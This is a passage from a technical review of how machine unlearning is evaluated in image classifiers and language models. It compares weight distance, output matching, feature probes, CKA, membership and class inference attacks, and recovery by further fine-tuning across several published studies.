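| Vision transformer, random photographs | Bad teacher: 32.8, 0.19 | LFSSD: 231.9, 0.00 |

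(UNSIR, bad teacher and LFSSD are published unlearning methods. In the bad-teacher method, the network learns from a deliberately incompetent one.)

The closest method has the smaller gap only in the third row, where the larger gap of 0.04 has a standard deviation of 0.08 across seeds. In the first and last rows, the closest method has the larger gap.

Most of these gaps are too small or too noisy to support any conclusion. In the second row, the attack flagged none of the forgotten photographs in the fine-tuned models. The gap comes entirely from the retrained models, whose average score was 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Ten results have about that average and spread if nine are close to zero and one is near 0.6, so a single unusual retraining run probably explains the gap. Two other methods in the same experiment have an identical gap.

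The last row shows the largest membership gap of the five, and the only one clearly larger than the noise. After the bad-teacher method, the attack flagged 19% of the forgotten photographs, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, while it flagged none in the retrained model. The forget set had only 18 photographs, so this amounts to three or four per run, but the gap recurred across seeds. On the comparison's other measures of resemblance, the bad-teacher model had the smallest weight distance from the retrained model and the closest accuracy on new photographs, and it tied for the closest accuracy on the forgotten ones. An auditor relying on those measures would therefore have chosen this model.

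LFSSD's zero, at seven times the distance, reflects damage to the network rather than good privacy. The damaged network recognised only 8% of new photographs, compared with 99% for the retrained one. This attack cannot work on a network that is uncertain about every face.

The attack itself may also be too weak. Andreou and colleagues raise this possibility for their experiments on deleting whole identities, where every gap was 0.05 or less. Their tables do not give the attack's score on the original model. If the attack could not identify the photographs before unlearning, its failure afterwards is not evidence that unlearning worked. Hayes and colleagues checked both of their attacks on the original model, and both passed.

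The bad-teacher result is evidence against ranking methods by weight distance, but it comes from a distance of 33, which nobody has shown to be small. To isolate the effect of distance, an experimenter could start from a retrained network and move its weights by several fixed amounts, once in random directions and once along the gradient of a deleted photograph. The experimenter would use the same training settings, photograph and per-example attack throughout. If deep networks behave like the linear classifier discussed earlier, moves along the gradient should help the attacker a great deal, even though random moves of the same length barely help.

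## Models that match retrained outputs but keep forgotten information inside

Weight distance ranks some leaky models ahead of safer ones, so an evaluator might compare outputs instead. If the clinic's unlearned network responds to every possible query as a retrained one would, someone who can only query it learns no more about the patient than they would from the retrained one. Most evaluations check for a much weaker match, and even a full match doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who can look inside the network.

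### Accuracy, averages and single photographs

Equal accuracy is the weakest standard for matching a retrained model's outputs. Suppose retrained networks classify the first of two forgotten photographs correctly and the second wrongly, while unlearned networks do the reverse. Both score 50%, so they meet the standard even though their outputs differ on both photographs.

Comparing average outputs can fail in the same way. A network's *margin* on a photograph measures how strongly it favours the correct class over the others, and is positive when the network answers correctly. If retrained networks give the two photographs margins of 3 and −1, and unlearned networks give them −1 and 3, both averages are 1. The histograms of the margins also match, but anyone who queries the networks with either photograph can tell them apart.

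Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, therefore compare outputs one photograph at a time. They retrain many models without the forget set, produce many unlearned models, and record every model's margin on the same photograph $x$. Their measure, the *KL divergence of margins* (KLoM), is

$$\text{KLoM}(x)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{retrained margins on }x\,\big\|\,\text{unlearned margins on }x\big).$$

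A value of zero means the two distributions are identical. If both are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_u$, the value is $(\mu_r-\mu_u)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=1$, the value for each photograph in the example is 8, even though the averages match.

Georgiev and colleagues used 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models for each comparison. They report the average and 95th percentile of KLoM scores separately for forgotten, retained and new images, which makes poor results on a minority of images harder to miss. KLoM also catches damage that a membership attack can miss. A network that answers at random treats forgotten and new images alike, so an attack that compares the two detects no difference. The network's KLoM score is still high, because retrained networks do not answer at random.

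This standard is hard to meet because each photograph has its own target, and an owner who has not retrained the model does not know what it is. Georgiev and colleagues found that SCRUB reached the targets for different CIFAR-10 images at different times, then overshot many of them.

One of their own methods, DM-Direct, avoids this problem by estimating how much each training example contributes to each output, then subtracting the forget set's contribution from the original model's output. If the original model gives a photograph a margin of 4 and the patient's three photographs contributed an estimated 1.5, the system returns 2.5. Measured by KLoM, the corrected outputs were close to a retrained model's for almost all images. But the system still contains the original network, unchanged. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that privacy may require deleting it, so they also fine-tune the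 network to produce the corrected outputs by itself.

An idealised version of this fine-tuning used a retrained model's actual outputs as targets. It took less than 5% of the computation of retraining, and the resulting model closely matched the retrained model's outputs, including on images outside the fine-tuning sample. The researchers infer that a network whose weights are close to the original's can make predictions similar to a retrained network's.

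### The same outputs from different features

An image classifier has two parts. A *feature extractor* turns the image into a list of numbers, called the image's *features* or *representation*. A final layer then turns the features into a score for each class, and different features can produce the same scores.

Suppose the final layer computes the score $h_1-h_2$ from two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$. A retrained network gives the patient's photograph the features (3, 1), so the score is 2. A second network has the same final layer, but its extractor adds (10, 10) to the features of every forgotten photograph and leaves the rest unchanged. The patient's features become (13, 11), and the score is still 2. The two networks give the same output for every photograph, but anyone who can compare the networks' features can tell which photographs were forgotten.

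Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove the general version. Let $W$ be the matrix of the final layer and let $z_0$ be a non-zero vector with $Wz_0=0$. Then

$$W(h+z_0)=Wh+Wz_0=Wh,$$

so adding $z_0$ to the features has no effect on the output. Such a vector always exists when there are more features than classes. A ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its final layer, so with ten classes at least 502 independent directions are invisible in the scores.

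The proof shows that such a network is possible, but not that any unlearning method would produce it. The extractor in the construction has to recognise exactly which photographs were forgotten, which ordinary unlearning does not require. Yong and colleagues describe the theorem as modest.

Weight distance is a better guide than output matching here. Features change continuously with the weights, so for any fixed photograph, a small enough weight distance keeps the features close to the retrained model's. But an attacker may still be able to extract information from a very small shift in the features, as in the weights, if no noise hides it.

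### Changing only the last layer

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, built a method that deliberately leaves every feature unchanged. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tried to remove one of the ten classes. Their method, *head distillation*, freezes everything except the final layer and trains that layer to imitate the original model's outputs with the forgotten class masked out, so that the other classes share its probability.

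This took 6.2 seconds, which was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than the five published methods in the comparison. Like those methods, it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Its membership-inference score was the closest of the six to the retrained model's, and its output distribution was the second closest. It was therefore among the best of the six by the usual tests, even though it left the feature extractor unchanged.

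Published unlearning methods can also suppress a class by changing only the final layer. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods under this restriction. When removing one CIFAR-10 class, all seven cut accuracy on it to 0.01% or less. Accuracy on the other classes was between 93.1% and 94.5%, compared with 91.4% to 94.3% when the same methods could change the whole network. There were exceptions in harder settings. For example, when the SVD method was used to remove three classes, the model still recognised 68% of the forgotten images after changes to only the final layer, though it also recognised 57% after changes to the whole network.

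Gao and colleagues explain the result using *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and each class's weight vector in the final layer points towards that mean. The network assigns an image to the class whose vector best matches the image's features, so turning a class's vector away from its mean is enough to suppress that class. For an idealised network with fixed features and an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, they prove that the forgotten class's vector ends up pointing in exactly the opposite direction. The network then never assigns that class's training images to it, but their features remain tightly clustered. In real networks, they measured the same separation between the forgotten class's vector and its mean, while the other classes' vectors and means stayed largely aligned.

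A *linear probe* tests whether the cluster is still useful. The researcher freezes the extractor and trains a new final layer on labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one. When Gao and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the original model recognised 94% of images from the forgotten class. It still recognised between 92% and 93% after unlearning with random labels or with SalUn, which mainly changes the weights that matter most for the forget set.

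However, the retrained model scored 77% despite never having trained on the class. Features that help recognise ships and birds also help recognise aeroplanes, so a good probe score does not by itself prove that any trace of the forgotten images survives. On CIFAR-100, with one class removed, the retrained model scored 85%, higher than the original model's 75%.

The baseline also depends on the probe. Jeon and colleagues trained their new final layers on only 2% of the data, about 1,000 images, of which roughly 100 would have come from the forgotten class. The retrained model then reached no more than 41%, while networks unlearned with random labels, SalUn or a bad teacher exceeded 82%. The relevant measure is therefore the gap between the unlearned and retrained models under the same probe. By that measure, both studies found that forgotten information clearly remained after unlearning with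 random labels or SalUn. In Gao and colleagues' test, the model unlearned with SCRUB reached 75% against the retrained model's 77%, so the probe detected no remaining information.

Jeon and colleagues also examined the earlier layers. For each layer, they estimated the *mutual information* between the features and whether an image belonged to the forgotten class, which measures how much the features reveal about that label. They summed each layer's excess over the retrained model and scaled the total so that the retrained model scored 0 and the original 1. SalUn scored 0.94 and SCRUB −0.06. But when they removed five classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, SalUn scored 0.34 and SCRUB 0.52, so a method that removes the excess information from one network may leave about half of it in another.

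### Comparing features with ten retrained models

Comparing features directly runs into the same trouble as comparing weights, because two equivalent networks may store their features in a different order. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) avoids this by comparing relationships between images. For each network, it records how similar the features of every pair of images are, then measures how well the two tables of similarities agree. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred features of the same images in two networks, one row per image, then

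$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F},$$

where the numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results.

For example, suppose a network has a single feature, with values 1, 1, −1 and −1 for four photographs. If a second network's values are −5, −5, 5 and 5, it groups the photographs the same way, and the CKA between the two networks is 1. If the second network's values are instead 1, −1, 1 and −1, it groups them differently, and the CKA is 0. Reordering, rotating or uniformly rescaling a network's features does not change CKA.

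Yong and colleagues used CKA to compare unlearned ResNet-18 models with ten retrained ones after removing a CIFAR-10 class. The ten models had different random seeds, which gave a range of normal variation from about 0.777 to 0.836 on the forget set. Another retrained model, held out as a check, averaged 0.800. The table gives the main results, with linear probe accuracy in the last column.

| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Membership score | CKA with retrained models, forget set | Probe accuracy on forget set |
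|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 81.1% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 26.3% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 40.2% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 4.2% | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0% | 4.9% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 10.8% | 0.627 | 83.4% |

(SSD weakens the weights most important to the forget set, and POUR-P alters the features just before the final layer.)

By accuracy, SCRUB almost matches the retrained model, with 0% on the forget set and 99.0% on the retain set, compared with 98.7% for the retrained model. But its CKA of 0.517 is far below the normal range and below the original model's 0.580, so by this measure unlearning moved its features further from the retrained model's. All seven methods that Yong and colleagues tested fell outside the normal range on the forget set.

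The range may be too narrow. All the CIFAR-10 networks, including the retrained ones, started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, so they may resemble one another more than networks trained from random weights would. SCRUB's gap is probably too large for a narrow range to explain all of it.

It is less clear that the gap represents forgotten information. SCRUB's features differ from retrained ones, but a linear probe recovers the forgotten class from them no better than from a retrained model. Of the four unlearned models in the table, POUR-P has the features most similar to the retrained model's, as measured by CKA, yet it also has the highest probe accuracy for the forgotten class, 38 points above the retrained model's.

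Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, also found that unlearning can move a model's outputs closer to a retrained model's while moving its features further away. They produced 234 unlearned models that answer questions about images, of which 170 still performed well on the retained data. Compared with the original model, 78% of those 170 were closer to the retrained model in accuracy, but 94% were further from it in their internal activations. They measured the average Euclidean distance between activations, which also includes changes unrelated to the forgotten data.

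### A membership score can be too low

The retrained model in the table has a membership score of 26.3%. It never trained on the forgotten class, so its score reflects how often this attack detects training that never happened. A score below 26.3% therefore shouldn't be taken as a sign of stronger forgetting. Yong and colleagues follow the usual reading, in which lower is better, and this would make Amnesiac, at 4.2%, the best of the methods.

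A score 22 points below the retrained model's differs from it more than SCRUB's score does, which is 14 points above. An attacker who knows what retrained models usually score can treat an unusually low score as a sign that someone suppressed the class. U-LiRA works in much the same way on individual photographs.

### How a removed class should look to the network

The next attack needs only a model's outputs, and it detects differences from a retrained model even when the accuracy matches exactly. A retrained network that has never trained on automobiles must still assign them to some class, usually "truck". *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025; published at ICML 2026) bases its *class membership inference attack* on this pattern.

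1. The attacker trains a few networks without the class in question, here automobiles.
2. For each remaining class, the attacker looks at the score these networks give it, and fits a simple rule that uses the score to separate test images of that class from all others.
3. The attacker applies the rules to test images of automobiles. The class whose rule accepts the most automobiles is the nearest neighbour, in this case trucks.
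4. The attacker fits a truck rule in the same way to the network under attack, and checks whether it accepts automobiles as often as it does in the retrained networks.

In retrained ResNet-18 models, the truck rule accepted 90.1% of automobiles. It accepted 9.7% after SCRUB and 6.5% after SalUn. Retrained networks varied by about one percentage point, so the gap is far too large to be chance. The pattern recurred when the researchers removed the digit 8 from MNIST (nearest neighbour 3) and beavers from CIFAR-100 (nearest neighbour shrews). The main experiments used three retrained networks and assumed access to the retain set, but the attack also worked with a single network trained on other images of the remaining classes.

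SCRUB did well under linear probes, and its features may hold no more usable information about the class than a retrained model's, but these results show that its outputs still reveal that unlearning took place. The results also show a limit of KLoM in its usual form, which reduces each output to one margin. Two networks can give the correct class the same margin but divide the remaining probability between trucks and ships quite differently.

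Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set came closest to retraining among the existing methods, at 76.7%. This is probably because it never pushes the model's predictions for automobiles, the forgotten class, away from any particular answer, whereas SCRUB and SalUn disturb those predictions.

Removing the forgotten class from the output is not enough to match a retrained network's outputs. Suppose the original network gives an image of an automobile probabilities of 97% for automobile, 2% for truck and 1% for ship. Dropping the automobile class and rescaling the rest gives 67% for truck and 33% for ship. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that retrained networks favour similar classes much more strongly than this. Their method, TREW, therefore multiplies each remaining probability by $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ measures the class's similarity to the forgotten one, and then rescales. With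 their setting of $\beta=10$, if the similarity score for trucks is 0.23 higher than for ships, the result is about 95% for truck and 5% for ship.

Head distillation imitates this same simple rescaling, so its outputs probably also differ from retrained ones in this respect, however well it did on coarser measures. Fine-tuning towards the tilted probabilities raised the truck figure to 83.6%, much closer to the retrained models' figure. U-LiRA still distinguished TREW's models from retrained ones 71% of the time, in a small test with three shadow models of each kind.

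### Who can read what remains

An attacker who sees only a model's outputs cannot read its features. If those outputs have the same distribution as a retrained model's for every input and every sequence of queries, the information left inside the network does not help this attacker. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests may then be good enough in practice.

The condition is much stronger than the one researchers check, which is agreement on the forget and retain sets. Models that agree on those sets can still differ on other inputs, and a residue that does not affect one question may affect another. Khan and colleagues trained some models with the answer options in varying order, unlearned part of the data, and then reordered the options again. On a set of science questions, the unlearned models answered 25% of the forgotten questions, while a model trained only on the retain set answered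 6%. An attacker can reorder the options without access to the model's activations.

Anyone who holds the weights can obtain hidden features as easily as the final answer. That includes everyone who downloads a published model and any auditor the owner lets inspect it. Some services also return features directly, for example so that customers can search for similar images, and those customers don't need the weights. Developers who freeze a network's extractor and train a new final layer for their own task might also find the remaining information, perhaps by accident. If the owner unlearned the class only in the old final layer, replacing that layer removes the entire effect of unlearning. An attacker with the weights can also train the whole network further, which Yong and colleagues tested separately.

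What these people can recover depends on what a class represents. In a face classifier where each class is one person, learning that a class used to exist reveals that the person was in the training data. In the clinic's network, each class is a diagnosis, so a probe that still separates melanomas from moles reveals little about the patient. The probe also needs labelled examples of melanomas to work. Yong and colleagues limit their conclusions to the removal of whole classes. They note that studying individual deletions would require a new set of retrained models for each forget set and a test aimed at the deleted examples. An attacker who wants to know about the patient's three photographs would have to find a feature that responds to those particular images and that a network trained only on the other 19,997 would not have learned from similar lesions.

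## Distance from the original model and recovery by further training

An attacker who has the weights can also continue to train the network. How easily this recovers the forgotten data may depend on how far unlearning moved the weights, $\lVert\theta_u-\theta_o\rVert_2$, called the *distance from the original*. Weight distance is instead measured from a retrained model.

### How the two distances constrain each other

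Let $g=\lVert\theta_o-\theta_r\rVert_2$ be the gap between the original and retrained models. By the triangle inequality,

$$\big|\,g-\lVert\theta_u-\theta_o\rVert_2\,\big|\;\le\;\lVert\theta_u-\theta_r\rVert_2\;\le\;g+\lVert\theta_u-\theta_o\rVert_2 .$$

Suppose the gap is 10. If unlearning moves the weights by 1, the weight distance is between 9 and 11, so the method has closed at most a tenth of the gap. If unlearning moves them by 10, the weight distance could be anything from 0 to 20, depending on the direction. If it moves them by 100, the weight distance is at least 90.

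If an unlearned model is at a weight distance of 1 from the retrained model, unlearning moved its weights by between 9 and 11. An unlearned model very close to the retrained one is therefore about as far from the original as the retrained one is, but a model can be that far from the original without being close to the retrained one.

### Suppressed or removed

A small change to the original weights may stop a network from using information without removing it. Suppose a hidden unit in the clinic's original network outputs 4 for the patient's unusual photograph and 1 for a similar photograph in the retain set. The network multiplies the unit's output by a weight of 1 to get its score for the correct diagnosis. An unlearning method then sets this output weight to 0. The patient's score falls from 4 to 0, but the new weights are only a distance of 1 from the original.

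The hidden unit still outputs 4 for the patient's photograph. If someone now trains the output weight on the retained photograph until that photograph's score is 1 again, the weight returns to 1 and the patient's score returns to 4, even though this training didn't use her photograph. In a retrained network, the unit might output 1 for the retained photograph and 0 for hers, and the same training would leave her score at 0.

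Staying near the original is not always a fault, because the gap itself may be small for a routine photograph.

### Recovery from retained data alone

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found this kind of recovery in image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and unlearned 500 atypical images of aeroplanes using a range of methods. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on the retain set for ten epochs.

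A retrained model classified slightly fewer than half of the forgotten images correctly, and fine-tuning barely changed that. Several unlearned models also started near 50%, but fine-tuning raised their accuracy on the forgotten images to nearly 100%. These included models unlearned with SCRUB, random labels, and Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes the features of forgotten images away from those in the original model. The result was similar when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes.

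The fine-tuning used none of the forgotten images, so it could not have taught the network about them directly. The retrained model did not improve after the same fine-tuning, so the retained images alone were not enough to learn the forgotten ones. The difference must come from something the unlearned weights still held.

The result depended on choosing atypical images, because the retrained model already classified typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes almost perfectly, leaving almost nothing to recover. It therefore matters most to a patient with a rare lesion. Further training recovers the network's correct label for an image, not the image itself, so an attacker would need the patient's photograph to notice the change.

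Siddiqui and colleagues also ran a simple membership attack that applies one threshold to the loss. Its accuracy was 51.6% on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the retrained one, both close to guessing. A per-example attack might have done better, but this one did not reveal the problem.

Fine-tuning the SCRUB model on unseen test images restored less accuracy on the forgotten images than fine-tuning it on the retain set. This is possibly because the original weights fit the retained and forgotten images together, so fine-tuning on the retained images pulls the network back towards a solution that fits both.

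### Linear mode connectivity

To find out why some methods resisted recovery better than others, Siddiqui and colleagues looked at the distance from the original and at *linear mode connectivity*. The latter concerns the models on the straight line between two sets of weights:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o+\alpha\,\theta_u,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

Two models are linearly connected if the network performs well at every point on the straight line between their weights. A *barrier* is a place on that line where performance collapses. For example, if a model has a single weight $w$ and the loss $(w^2-1)^2$, the loss is 0 at $w=-1$ and $w=1$ but rises to 1 at $w=0$, so a barrier separates the two solutions.

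There was a barrier between the original and retrained models, even though both started from the same random weights, but none between the original and SCRUB models. Methods with some resistance to recovery, such as fine-tuning on the retain set with a penalty on large weights, produced a barrier and moved the weights further than SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or random labels did.

Siddiqui and colleagues found distance from the original model to be the more reliable of the two measures. A method they used specifically to create a barrier left the weights fairly close to the original model's. On CIFAR-10 it resisted recovery less well than methods that moved the weights far, but on CIFAR-100 it was quite resistant.

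A small distance from the original model can also let rounding undo the unlearning. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.731 to 0.734, rounding to two decimals, as owners do to save memory, turns both values into 0.73. Siddiqui and colleagues cite work in which such rounding restored forgotten knowledge in language models, but their own image classifiers were not vulnerable to it.

### Pushing the model away from the original

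Siddiqui and colleagues then tried to increase the distance on purpose. One method, *Weight Dist Reg*, fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. With $\lambda$ as the strength of the reward, it minimises something of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_o\rVert_2 .$$

Another method, *Weight Distortion*, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. This resembles the noisy fine-tuning used in certified unlearning, but the noise is not calibrated to give a guarantee. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise moves the model an L2 distance of about $0.02\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 66$ in weight space.

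Both methods resisted recovery much better than earlier ones on CIFAR-10. The table compares Weight Distortion with fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights, before and after the attack that uses only retained data.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy before attack | Forget-set accuracy after attack | Test accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with penalty | 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
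| Fine-tuning with penalty | 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Fine-tuning with penalty | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight Distortion worked after a single epoch, but the attack still raised forget-set accuracy by 13 to 18 points, while that of the retrained model hardly changed. Weight Distortion also lowered accuracy on new images. Siddiqui and colleagues found across their experiments that the most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy, which makes it hard to separate the effect of distance from that of general damage to the model. They also ran each experiment only once, and Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable when they reused its settings on the larger ResNet-34 without retuning them.

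Like calibrated noise, the noise in Weight Distortion increases weight distance. It is almost perpendicular to the direction of the retrained model, so if the network started 30 away from that model, noise of length 66 would put it about $\sqrt{30^2+66^2}\approx 72$ away, before any fine-tuning.

### Which weights moved

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) object that distance from the original model measures how far the weights moved but not which ones moved. If only distance mattered, random damage to the weights would protect as well as careful unlearning. Most of their experiments used Llama models with 1 or 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on biographies of fictional authors. They unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of the biographies, then fine-tuned the resulting models for one epoch on the retained biographies, the forgotten ones or both.

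The measure of recovery was *extraction strength*, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word once it has the beginning. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to reproduce the rest, its extraction strength is 0.75.

Their alternative to distance is the *Forget–Retain Alignment Gap* (FRAG). For each weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ of a layer to output $i$, they measure how active the input is on forgotten text, $x_j^f$, and on retained text, $x_j^r$. They then compute two importance scores:

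$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $D$ holds the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, then

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

A high FRAG means that unlearning mainly changed weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the retained text. Take a layer with two weights of size 1. The first weight's input has an activation of 4 on forgotten text and 1 on retained text, and the second weight's input has an activation of 1 on forgotten text and 4 on retained text. Then $F=(4,\,0.25)$ and $R=(0.25,\,4)$. Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of $0.998-0.062\approx 0.94$, while changing both equally gives $0.75-0.75=0$. Making either change a hundred times larger multiplies the distance from the original model by a hundred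 but leaves FRAG the same.

Chen and colleagues explain why this might predict recovery. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation of its input. If an input is inactive on retained text, training on that text cannot change the weights attached to it, so it cannot undo an edit to those weights. In the clinic example, the patient's score returned because the hidden unit also responded to the retained photograph. Chen and colleagues note that the argument weakens if the attacker has some of the forgotten data, because that data activates the inactive inputs again.

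They compared the two predictors on 30 unlearned models, using the attack with both retained and forgotten biographies. The rank correlation with recovery was −0.36 for distance from the original and −0.78 for FRAG. A negative correlation means that models with higher scores tended to recover less. Six of the 30 models came from their own method, *Forget–Retain Pruning* (FRP), which sets to zero the weights that matter for the forgotten text but not for the retained text. Without these six, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for FRAG. Among the remaining models with 3 billion weights, the correlation for distance was slightly positive, at 0.13.

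The scores that Chen and colleagues publish for individual models do not reproduce their reported FRAG correlations. For the 24 models without FRP, the published distances give a correlation of −0.10, as reported, but the published FRAG scores give only about −0.3. Rounding creates ties among the published scores, but no way of breaking them gives a correlation stronger than −0.4. Their evidence that distance predicts recovery poorly is therefore stronger than their evidence that FRAG predicts it well.

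Comparing models at nearly equal distances more directly supports the idea that the choice of weights matters. An existing pruning method moved the 1-billion-weight model by 120, and the attack raised extraction strength by 0.144. FRP moved the model by 123, and the same attack raised extraction strength by only 0.049. Some of FRP's advantage may come from greater damage to the model, since it scored 0.37 for general usefulness, compared with 0.50 for the other method.

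### Why random damage looks like resistance

In another test, Chen and colleagues added random noise to a 14-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.004 per weight, but it altered about 10 billion weights, so it moved the model a distance of 404, nearly as far as FRP did (443).

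The noise removed almost none of the hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the hazardous questions was 56.2%, compared with 58.3% for the untouched model, and fell to 53.5% after fine-tuning on retained data. Fine-tuning could not recover knowledge the model had never lost, so the large distance and lack of recovery alone would have made the model look highly resistant. The noisy model scored 0.004 on FRAG and the FRP model 0.092, because random noise changes the weights that matter for forgotten and retained text alike.

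Damaging the weights can also reduce recovery by ruining the model. When Chen and colleagues set the largest 3% of weights in certain layers to zero, the model moved a distance of 236 from the original. Further training did not recover the forgotten answers, but the model's usefulness had fallen to zero.

Linear mode connectivity did not carry over to language models either. Chen and colleagues found no barrier in 42 models that had undergone FRP or methods that change nearly all the weights, so the measure could not rank them.

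Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. FRAG distinguishes methods that edit selected weights from those that change nearly all of them, but ranks the latter only coarsely. They tested three benchmarks and a few model families. FRP also lowered the Qwen model's score on a general knowledge test from 78.8% to 66.8%.

### Recovery compared with a retrained model

If an attacker fine-tunes on forgotten data, even a model that never trained on the data will learn some of it. The next table shows extraction strength in another experiment by Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned 1-billion-weight models on retained and forgotten biographies for up to ten epochs. The retrained model is the same base model fine-tuned on only the retained biographies. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on forgotten text, and NPO trains the model to give the forgotten answers a lower probability.

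| Epochs of the attack | Retrained | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The retrained model reached 0.365 after ten epochs, so 0.365 of the FRP model's 0.752 could reflect ordinary learning. The rest is evidence that information survived unlearning. RMU looked best before the attack, with a score lower than the retrained model's, but looked worst after one epoch.

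A test of recovery also needs an effective attack. With one optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, the attack left the RMU model's extraction strength at its starting value of 0.035. Changing only the optimiser raised the result to 0.597. An evaluator who had tried only the weaker optimiser would have concluded that RMU resists relearning.

Yong and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 models whose features they had compared with those of retrained models. They fine-tuned each model on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until it recognised at least 90% of new images from that class.

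| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

(POUR-D is a variant of POUR-P that trains the network to imitate POUR-P's altered features.)

SSD and POUR-D recovered faster than any retrained model and kept more of their accuracy on other classes, which suggests that information about the class remained. SCRUB's rapid recovery is much weaker evidence, because the attack may only have taught the model to assign every image to the forgotten class, which would score 100% on that class and 0% on all others.

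Failure to relearn a class within a fixed number of epochs does not prove that the information is gone. The attack never recovered the class after Amnesiac unlearning, yet the linear probe had detected it much more often from that method's features than from a retrained model's. The exact relearning speeds are also uncertain because each method had only three runs.

### When the comparison reverses

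Mandal and Gottwald (2025) studied image-generating models in *UNO*. Their unlearning method trains on the retain set while pushing the gradients for forgotten and retained data toward being perpendicular, so that learning from one interferes less with the other. They used it to stop a model trained on MNIST from generating the digit 1, and a model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, from generating faces labelled male.

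They then fine-tuned each model for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images and measured how much the share of generated images from the forgotten class changed. Dividing this change by the change in a retrained model gives 1 if the two relearn equally. For UNO, the ratio was 0.27 on MNIST and 1.36 on CelebA. Three other methods tested on both datasets also had ratios below 1 on MNIST (0.26 to 0.29) and above 1 on CelebA (1.33 to 1.53).

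Mandal and Gottwald take the MNIST result as a sign that the model had truly forgotten the digit, and the CelebA result as a sign that information about male faces remained. The CelebA result is consistent with their interpretation, but both results come from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement. If the share of male faces had risen by 20 percentage points in the retrained model, a ratio of 1.36 would mean a rise of 27 points in the unlearned model. The standard error of that seven-point difference would be about five points. All four methods are compared with the same retrained model, so if that model happened to relearn unusually slowly, all four ratios would be higher.

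A ratio below 1 is even harder to interpret, because a model that has truly lost the data should relearn it about as fast as a retrained one. A ratio of 0.27 may mean that unlearning left the model with weights that make the digit 1 unusually hard to learn. Plain gradient ascent had a ratio of zero, but its model had stopped producing recognisable digits.

### What fast or slow relearning proves

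Transfer learning gives a reason to treat fast relearning as evidence of incomplete unlearning. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, point out that networks pretrained on relevant data learn a new task faster than networks with random weights, even if both start with the same accuracy. They therefore fine-tune a model on the forget set and add up, over all steps, how far its error is above the lowest it could reach. They call this sum the *relearning convergence delay*. If the errors above the minimum are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the delay is 1.0. If the model relearns more slowly, with 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the delay is 1.7.

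By the same argument, the clinic's retrained network may also have a short delay, because it has trained on thousands of similar lesions. A delay therefore means little unless it is compared with the retrained network's delay.

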